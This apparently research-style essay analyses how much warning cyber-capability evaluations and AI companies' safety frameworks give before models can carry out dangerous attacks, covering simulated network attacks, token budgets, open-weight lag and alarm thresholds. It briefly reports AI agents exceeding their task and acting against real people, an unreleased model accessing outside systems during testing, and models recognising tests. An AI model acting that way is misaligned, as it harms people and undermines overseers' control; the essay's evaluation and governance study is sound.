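Electricity and computers, like the dial telephone, took decades to spread through the economy. In the lecture, Jones attributes this to everything that had to change with them, including factory design and how firms were organised. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) says factories finished switching to electricity in the 1940s, well over half a century after Thomas Edison began work on electric lighting. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that political change can also be a weak link for AI.

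A single malicious user avoids most of these delays.

| Source of delay | Firm | Single malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The work must be good enough nearly every time | One success may be enough |
| Organisation | Managers must redesign jobs and retrain staff | Little to change |
| Approval | Budgets, contracts, sometimes regulators | None, apart from getting around a model's safeguards |
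| Physical supplies | Machines and buildings | None for a purely digital attack; materials and a laboratory for a biological one |

Safeguards on the models can also cause delay, if they work. Jones says people can easily get around the safeguards on every current model. A user who can't may have to wait for a less protected model with the same ability. Large attackers also face some of the problems that firms do. A military has chains of command and rules on human control of weapons, and a criminal group that wants to attack thousands of targets has to organise the work and collect the money.

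Suppose attackers were as slow as firms, each waiting five years on average before using a new capability, with a constant chance of acting on any given day. Half of them would act within three and a half years, but the first of a hundred attackers would act after about 18 days on average. Slow firms hold down economic statistics because these measure what firms do in total, but for a severe harm, the first attacker may matter more than the typical one.

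The number of people with access matters for the same reason. Jones thinks the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly because only a few parties could start one, and asks what would happen if eight billion people each had a red button. If one in a hundred million were willing to press it, that would be 80 people.

A delay that every attacker shares is more useful. If a project requires a laboratory that takes at least a year to set up, the first attack will take at least a year, however many attackers try. This is another reason to protect physical barriers, and it makes digital attacks likely to follow a new capability more quickly than biological ones.

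Defenders usually face the same bottlenecks as firms. A hospital that wants to protect its network has to find weaknesses, test repairs, schedule interruptions and persuade someone to pay for the work. AI can help find and fix flaws. CSIS reports that the systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches. But a patch protects a hospital only after somebody installs it, and an attacker can use any flaw that remains. The delays that slow AI's benefits can therefore slow the defender's response while leaving the attacker's preparation almost unchanged.

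### Which economic findings apply to misuse

The O-ring calculation applies to any harmful project whose steps must all succeed, and so does the finding that improving the last weak step achieves more than improving a strong one. Production models usually take the available workers as given, but misuse requires a separate calculation for each kind of attacker, because a step that stops a novice may be routine for an expert.

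The weak-link limits on economic growth don't limit harm, because the same low elasticity that keeps the gain from perfect software small makes losing software extremely damaging. Differences among users smooth an industry's growth, but they don't delay the first harm. If the three-task firms described earlier were attackers, the public would be in danger as soon as the first one switched.

Slow growth and stable employment are therefore poor evidence that serious misuse is still far away. Even if the economy takes decades to change, as in Jones's simulations, a few people with the right skills could become able to do great damage within a few years.

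## How much warning did cyber evaluations give in 2025 and 2026?

If growth and employment figures can't show when serious misuse becomes possible, we have to rely on tests of the models. Hacking is a good field for checking how well such tests work, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both single skills and progress through a complete attack until a model finished the attack in April 2026. The single-skill tests gave the first sign a year before that, but the evidence that most accurately predicted the date came only about two months before.

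### Short tasks and one long attack

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes its component tests, which are 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest typically require more than ten years' experience. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack described earlier, a model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI limits the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model can read and write in each attempt. The limit for "The Last Ones" is 100 million.

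| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | – |
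| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Best US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The average for Opus 4.5 is inferred from that of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2's average in the joint report is step 11.

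The last column shows the finish rate that the earlier 32-step formula gives for each average. Models finished less often than this in every row, probably because many runs stop at the same few hard steps. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that AISI's first result came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a stronger version to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The published completion rate of 3 in 10 therefore described a weaker model than the one those organisations already had.

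### What a forecaster could have said at each date

Models first succeeded at expert-level short tasks in April 2025, twelve months before any completed a full attack. Those early successes were a good reason for a forecaster to start testing for complete attacks, but they didn't show when a model would complete one.

By November 2025, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, at 16 minutes. An attack that takes an expert 20 hours is 75 times as long, or a little over six doublings away. At eight months per doubling, models would be able to complete such an attack in late 2029. The institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling moves that date to early 2028, which is still almost two years too late.

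The step counts gave much better warning. Between Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, the average rose from about 11 steps to 16. If it had kept rising by five steps every three months, it would have reached 22 around the end of May and 32 around the end of November. Mythos Preview reached 22 in April, less than two months ahead of that trend.

An average of 32 means that every run succeeds, so the first success has to come before the average reaches 32. A forecaster in February could have treated the end of November as the latest plausible date. For the earliest date, the forecaster could have used the equal-steps formula, which implied that Opus 4.6 should already be finishing about one run in five. The first completion came between these dates, nearer the early one. This was a fairly good forecast, though a trend based on only two models could easily have been wrong.

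| Signal | Date | Months before first full completion | Date it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert-level short tasks solved | April 2025 | 12 | None |
| Time horizon doubling every 8 months | November 2025 | 5 | Late 2029 |
| Opus 4.5 averages about 11 steps | November 2025 | 5 | None by itself |
| Time horizon doubling every 4.7 months | February 2026 | 2 | Early 2028 |
| Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps | February 2026 | 2 | Between February and November 2026 |
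| AISI reports that token limits hide ability | March 2026 | 1 | Sooner than the horizons implied |
| First full completion | April 2026 | 0 | – |

The completion rate gave no lead at all. It was zero for every model until it was three in ten.

People outside the institute had less notice than the table suggests. The leads for the step counts start at each model's release, but testing and publication take time. The 4.7-month estimate was still internal in February, and the institute's public post on it also covered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had already exceeded the trend.

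Outsiders did have another estimate by early April. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports work by Lyptus Research on 291 tasks. Lyptus found that the leading models of February had a horizon of about three hours, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it would reach 20 hours in the middle of 2027. But when Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Starting from 10.5 hours, the horizon would reach 20 hours in July 2026 at the same rate.

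### Why the time horizons pointed to the wrong year

The time horizons and the long attack used very different success rates and token limits. The 16-minute horizon is for success on 80% of attempts with at most 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview counted as completing the long attack when it succeeded on 30% of attempts with up to 100 million tokens. A model that is years from meeting the first standard can be months from meeting the second.

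Rough corrections for both differences remove most of the error. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 5.5 times its 80% horizon. Multiplying Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes by both factors gives almost nine hours. Reaching 20 hours then takes only 1.2 more doublings, which puts the date between March and July 2026, depending on the doubling time.

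This calculation uses hindsight. The factor of six comes from a newer model, and newer models gain more from extra tokens, so it is probably too high for Sonnet 4.5. The factor of 5.5 comes from software tasks. The close match with April is partly luck, but the calculation shows that the choice of token limit and success rate can shift a forecast by years.

A token limit particularly hides a model's ability to complete a whole attack. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow almost in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had kept to the 2.5 million it used for its time horizons, the completion rate would have stayed at zero in April 2026, and possibly for much longer.

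In March 2026, a month before it saw the first completion, AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of its short tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The post correctly warned, without giving a date, that the usual limits could substantially understate how close models were to dangerous thresholds.

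The token limit also affects the measured speed of progress. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months.

An attacker with a moderate budget can use more tokens than an evaluator's limit allows. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Evaluation is expensive mainly because testers have to run many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

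Even the April date depends on the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how five models' scores on the long attack changed as they used more tokens. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, so more tokens would hardly have helped. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. The other three, including Opus 4.6, were still improving at 100 million tokens. With a few hundred million tokens, Opus 4.6 might have finished the attack in February, in which case its average of 16 steps gave no advance warning.

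### A jump in one skill

Token limits can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also rose well above the trend in short tasks, because AISI tested every model on that trend with the same limit. The trend was fairly solid. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months instead of 4.7, and METR's separate results for software give 4.2 months.

AISI can't measure how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of its short tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. As with METR's tasks in the same months, progress was fastest just when the tasks became too easy to measure it.

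In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anyone planning around that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's April 2026 abilities in about November.

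Epoch AI's figure partly depends on AISI's results, since the index includes AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, and the networks contributed to the jump. But several other benchmarks also show large gains.

The jump was mainly in exploiting flaws that someone has already found. It is less clear how much models improved at finding them. In April and May, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% and 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, so much of the rise may have come from searching harder. At curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

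An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it. If models could already find flaws well, exploiting them was the bottleneck in many attacks. A forecaster who tracked models' ability to find flaws would have seen little change in April.

The surprise therefore had more than one cause. Because the steps of the long attack depend on one another, the completion rate stayed at zero while the average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16. But the forecasts based on single skills failed because progress in an important skill sped up, and they would have failed even if attacks had only one step.

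### Ten attempts on an undefended network

The change from no completions to three in ten runs is, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. If Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview had been equally good, all three completions would still have fallen to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A model with a 10% chance of finishing each run has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Kimi K3 had nearly the same average as Opus 4.6 and finished once. The rise in the average from 16 to 22 makes a real improvement likely, but Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish the attack occasionally, even though it never did in these tests.

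For most of this period AISI had only two simulated networks. The second, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the section with ordinary computers, so the test didn't show whether it could handle the industrial section. By May, the newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A bottleneck early in a chain of tasks hides what a model can do later in the chain. This bottleneck disappeared within weeks, without the release of a new model.

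Both networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts inside, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. "The Last Ones" also includes a deliberate route to full control. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The completion in April was therefore an early signal for the owner of a well-defended network, as the expert-level short tasks had been a year before. The next signal came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder network, with stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. Both of OpenAI's Astra models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, solved it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,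 never solved it. Judged by completions alone, this was an even sharper change than the one in April.

About eight months passed between the two announcements, but AISI's testing was disrupted for part of that time. During an evaluation AISI reported in August, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most evaluation work around 1 October. Such a pause shortens warning time because models keep improving while nobody measures them.

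### How long before anyone can download the same ability

Defenders may get a second interval, between when a closed model first completes an attack and when an open-weight model can do the same. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and the developer can't take it back. During the interval, organisations with access to the closed model can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

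In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the long attack it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gave less weight to the long attack because it had so few simulated networks, but the difference fits the general pattern that models do well on component tasks before they can complete whole attacks.

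All of these comparisons used closed models from before the April jump, and AISI cautioned that they didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. The first evidence came within weeks from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with the download to follow by the 27th. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting "The Last Ones", which it finished once in ten attempts, about three and a half months after a closed model first did.

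By other measures Kimi K3 was further behind. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6 had averaged more than five months earlier. On 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. So an open-weight model can complete an attack for the first time well before it matches the closed model that did so first, and the date of that first success matters more to someone who needs to succeed only once.

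Later estimates are close to AISI's. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available for download in November, matched a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

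The lag doesn't protect against people who already have a closed model and can get around its safeguards. It also doesn't show how many people will use an open one, which may depend partly on price. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, so an attacker can afford many attempts with either. DeepSeek's model got less far than Sonnet 4.5, though.

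Defenders can still use the lag to estimate roughly when open-weight models will gain a capability. GPT-6 Astra was in use by autumn 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can take over a network like "Zero Energy" should be available for download in the first half of 2027.

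## How much warning do evaluation-based safety rules assume?

In early 2026, the best sign that a model would soon complete a whole simulated attack came about two months ahead. AI companies' safety rules rely on the same kind of sign, because they tie safeguards to test results. The rules work only if the tests give the company enough warning to prepare those safeguards.

### A flood gauge for AI

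Suppose a town floods when its river reaches five metres, and a storm raises the river ten centimetres an hour. An alarm at four metres gives people ten hours to put up barriers. But if someone reads the gauge only every three hours, the water may pass four metres just after a reading, so the town can count on only seven hours. In an AI company's safety rule, the gauge is a dangerous-capability evaluation, the five-metre mark is the danger level, the metre below it is the safety buffer, and the barriers are the safeguard.

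*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how a developer can set the buffer as either a number of months or an amount of "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The developer then looks for test scores that indicate a model is one buffer away from the danger level.

A buffer measured in effective compute lasts less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had a sixfold buffer. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year to illustrate a normal pace of progress. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold growth per year, it lasts 4.9 months. A buffer measured in months avoids this problem but requires a forecast of how much models will improve in that time. Google DeepMind's researchers assume that capabilities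 won't jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power, but they make no such assumption about calendar time.

It is hard to know which test score means that a dangerous capability is six months away. Evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so they may test whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Nobody knows how a score on this component test translates into months before a working weapon.

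Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. In October 2024 it reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It dropped the figure. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

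Dropping a number that nobody could measure was reasonable, but the longer interval between tests leaves less time to respond. At ninefold yearly growth, a sixfold buffer leaves at least 6.8 months with tests every three months and at least 3.8 months with tests every six.

### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the latest version on 2 December. It defines its danger levels mostly by whole outcomes. One example is a model that lets a well-funded team carry out the "end-to-end" design and deployment of a new biological weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred people with the necessary expertise. The policy doesn't specify in advance which tests determine whether a model has reached a level, so evaluators can combine component tests, end-to-end tests and other evidence.

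The policy sets no buffer either. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers the models it had on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model within a month if Anthropic recognises the danger, but may have to wait up to seven months if it doesn't.

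The length of the warning became more important when Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A pause would give the company as much time as it needed to finish the safeguards. Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker.

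Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Without a guaranteed pause, the safeguards have to be ready within whatever warning the tests give, even if Anthropic's argument is right about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic can still choose to stop. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

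OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. OpenAI can test the finished model and hold it back until the safeguards are ready, so this level requires no forecast. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, so the warning has to come before the model is finished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rule, which also covers models that OpenAI has "forecasted to reach" Critical and halts their development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI starts with "scalable" evaluations and can order a "deep dive" if they indicate that a model is close to Critical. Tests that are easy enough to repeat often will tend to be component tests, leaving more of the end-to-end testing to the deep dives.

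In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but the update came late. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

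OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. OpenAI now also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company can wait at each review, which reduces the damage from a late warning. But the first review comes after training, which is too late to prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing.

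In its 2025 account, Google DeepMind relied more openly on forecasts and planned to prepare safeguards based on when it expected a model to reach a threshold. Its tests were mostly proxies for the dangerous activity. It preferred tests with milestones to pass-or-fail tests because milestones show gradual improvement.

### The alarm at Anthropic in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. This is a judgment about the whole research effort, so neither component tests nor end-to-end tests of a single model can settle it.

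*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met before a test of any one model had shown this. The company based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it said it was uncertain.

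METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared it met. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Setting the threshold well below the danger level, rather than at it, can leave room for a four-month delay.

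### What better tests buy

Bova and colleagues simulated such delays with the model described earlier, in which tests detect danger at a rate *r* per unit of the true danger level, *y*. When *r* is constant, the "bias", their term for the gap between *y* and the highest danger level that a test has demonstrated, settles at about 1/*r*.

In the simplest simulation, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and crosses the threshold at 5. The simulation compares a weak set of tests with one four times as sensitive, and the results match detection rates of 0.5 and 2. It then assumes that evaluators have hardly any tests for dangers above 6, so the detection rate falls to 0.1 there.

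| | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, good tests at every level | 1.5 steps | 0.5 steps |
| Chance of never noticing the crossing | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Average delay, few tests above level 6 | 1.27 steps | just under 0.5 steps |
| Chance of never noticing the crossing | 40% | 9% |

The weak tests' average delay looks shorter without the harder tests only because it excludes cases in which evaluators never notice the crossing. If the threshold lies in the range with few tests, evaluators using either set miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. METR and the AI Security Institute came close to this position in 2026, when models solved nearly all their hardest tasks.

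The same model gives the size of buffer needed. If the alarm level is *b* units below the danger level, the chance that the alarm has sounded by the time danger arrives is 1 − exp(−*rb*). For a 90% chance, the strong tests need a buffer of 1.15 units and the weak tests need 4.6. If responding to the alarm takes time, the buffer must be larger.

Bova and colleagues vary how sensitive the tests are and keep the interval between them fixed, but the gain from testing more often is easy to estimate. If a model is equally likely to cross the alarm level at any moment between two tests, the average wait for the next test is half the interval. Testing every three months instead of every six therefore shortens the wait by 1.5 months on average and by three at most. Repeating old tests has limited benefit, though, because in their model only tests of levels that AI has newly reached give new information.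 Bova and colleagues advise splitting the budget between tests just ahead of current models and harder tests near the threshold, because the bias grows over time if evaluators run only the first kind, and they can't see the trend if they run only the second.

They also simulate companies that cut spending on new tests under competitive pressure. At first the estimates become more accurate, because earlier spending had funded tests of dangers still to come. Just past the threshold, those tests run out and the bias grows rapidly, so society may be most confident in its tests shortly before they fail. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

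The model simplifies by putting all danger on a single scale, so it can't distinguish completing nine of an attack's ten steps from carrying out a weaker version of the whole attack. It also leaves out false alarms, so a larger buffer appears to have no downside.

### Does the warning sign have to come first?

A buffer helps only if some measurable sign appears before the dangerous capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot count on this. They say the time between the sign and the capability may be shorter than the time between tests, or the two may appear together because one underlying improvement causes both.

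A model's measured ability can change quickly. On a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Nobody had trained a new model, so a rule that required new tests only after more training would have missed the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, which is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

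The best reply is that an AI can't reliably complete a project while failing at a step the project needs. If evaluators identify steps that the AI can't avoid, they can therefore count on it succeeding at those steps no later than at the whole project. A single fix could make every step work at once, though, and then the AI would start passing the component tests and the end-to-end test on the same day. In hacking, models solved expert-level short tasks a year before one finished a full attack, but one field can't show that there will always be a gap.

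Even without early warning, developers can test the finished model and not release it if it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work against misuse in principle, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities and that nobody steals the model. They doubt that current evaluators meet these conditions. Testing the finished model may also be too late if the model could cause harm during training or internal use.

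Their objection is therefore strongest against rules for internal use, such as OpenAI's Critical level, and weaker against rules for release. It is also a reason to make the buffer large enough to cover a jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so a hacking buffer that allowed less than seven months for surprises would have been too small for that model.

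### A budget of months

We can put these pieces together for the 32-step chain used earlier. Let *H* be the time in which the failure rate of a single step halves. The alarm sounds when steps fail at the rate *f*ₐ, and the danger level is a failure rate of *f*_d. The buffer in months is

*H* × log₂(*f*ₐ/*f*_d).

The warning has to cover the testing interval, the time to analyse the results, and the response time. In the table, *H* is four months and the danger level is the point where the whole chain succeeds half the time, which means each step fails 2.1% of the time. The table allows one month for analysis and assumes the worst case, in which a model passes the alarm level just after a test. The last three columns show the months left for a response.

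| Alarm when one step succeeds | Whole chain then succeeds | Buffer (months) | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 3 months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | under 0.1% | 15.6 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| 84% | 0.4% | 11.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 92% | 7% | 7.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 96% | 27% | 3.6 | −3.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

One of Anthropic's safeguards gives a realistic idea of how long a response takes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of building a system that finds ways around Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic finished on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target date.

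If the response takes seven and a half months, an alarm set at 84% leaves just enough time when tests run every three months, but not when they run every six. An alarm set at 92% is too late even with monthly tests. At 84%, the whole chain succeeds about once in 265 attempts, so ten end-to-end attempts would almost certainly all fail. An alarm early enough for this response therefore has to come from component tests or a count of completed steps.

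The result is sensitive to the pace of progress. If failures halve every two months, all the buffers shrink by half, and none of the alarms in the table leaves seven and a half months. Allowing seven months for a jump like Mythos Preview's has a similar effect. With tests every three months, even the alarm at 68% then leaves only 4.6 months. The result is just as sensitive to the danger level. An attacker who accepts a 10% chance of success is ready almost seven months before one who wants 50%.

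Besides setting the alarm lower, a developer can prepare a safeguard before the alarm, which shortens the response, or slow the growth of capabilities, which lengthens every buffer in proportion. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should do the latter so that risk prevention has time to keep up. If failures halved every eight months instead of four, the alarm at 92% with tests every three months would leave 11.2 months for a response instead of 3.6.

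### Eighteen months for a law

Governments need more time than companies. As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

| Response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a running job's output after a halt order | up to 35 seconds |
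| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days |
| Anthropic builds its automated search for weaknesses | 7.5 months |
| Most measures of the SAFE AI Act start after enactment | 18 months |

No alarm in the month budget gives 18 months of warning. To give that much with tests every three months, an alarm would have to sound when a model still fails a single step about 97% of the time, which indicates very little. Progress in hacking was almost as fast. If Congress had passed such a law in April 2025, when models first solved expert-level short tasks, most of it would have taken effect in October 2026. That is six months after a model completed a full simulated attack and one month before Google reported an attack that AI had run from end to end. This doesn't count the time Congress needs to pass a law.

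A legislature therefore has to pass the law before an evaluation gives warning, so that a test result can trigger a power that already exists. The 18 months are needed only once, and after that the draft's measures would leave more time to respond in several ways. Government evaluators inside the companies could see results before a report is published. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would lengthen every buffer.

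Company safeguards can start much sooner, but the company can also withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its unconditional commitment to pause. Existing law only partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but only for the risk that they evade oversight.

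Amodei has since proposed a legally required pause of 60 to 90 days after the training of each new frontier model, according to RBC's *Глава Anthropic предложил меры по сдерживанию темпов развития ИИ* (2026). The pause wouldn't depend on any forecast. It would be long enough to test a model and restrict who may use it, but not to build a safeguard that takes seven and a half months, unless the developer had already started.

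### The price of an early alarm

The month budget is a reason to set alarms at low thresholds, but low alarms often sound when no harm would follow. Suppose one alarm in ten would lead to serious harm if nobody responded. The chance that none of the first three would have done so is then 73%. People who have responded three times and seen no harm may refuse to respond a fourth time. From outside, a successful response looks the same as a response to a false alarm, because no harm follows in either case.

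Bova and colleagues list the dismissal of early warnings among the barriers to effective testing. Staff under a tight deadline may decide that a warning is a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying that decision, perhaps with new tests designed for the purpose. The company then treats the model as safe even though its evaluators detected the danger in time.

Premature alarms are hard to avoid when the length of the chain is uncertain. An alarm set at 84% success per step comes about a year before a 32-step project reaches a 50% chance of success. If the dangerous project has 320 steps, the same alarm comes about 25 months ahead. A company that restricts a useful model for two years while competitors sell theirs will face strong pressure to conclude that it set the alarm too low.

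A company can then move the threshold. Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times, according to its change log. In October 2024 it downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards. Reaching a checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer requires them automatically. In the same update Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research. It split that threshold in two in March 2025, redefined it in the February 2026 rewrite, clarified it in April and revised it again in July.

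In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue in that case. This reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway progress. But it also means that AI could take over much of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace doesn't rise.

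Early thresholds are partly guesses, and a company that never corrected them would guard against the wrong things. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse, especially when the company changes a threshold as its models approach it. They could judge better if the company also published whether each new model crosses the old threshold.

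## Which measurements would give earlier or more reliable warning?

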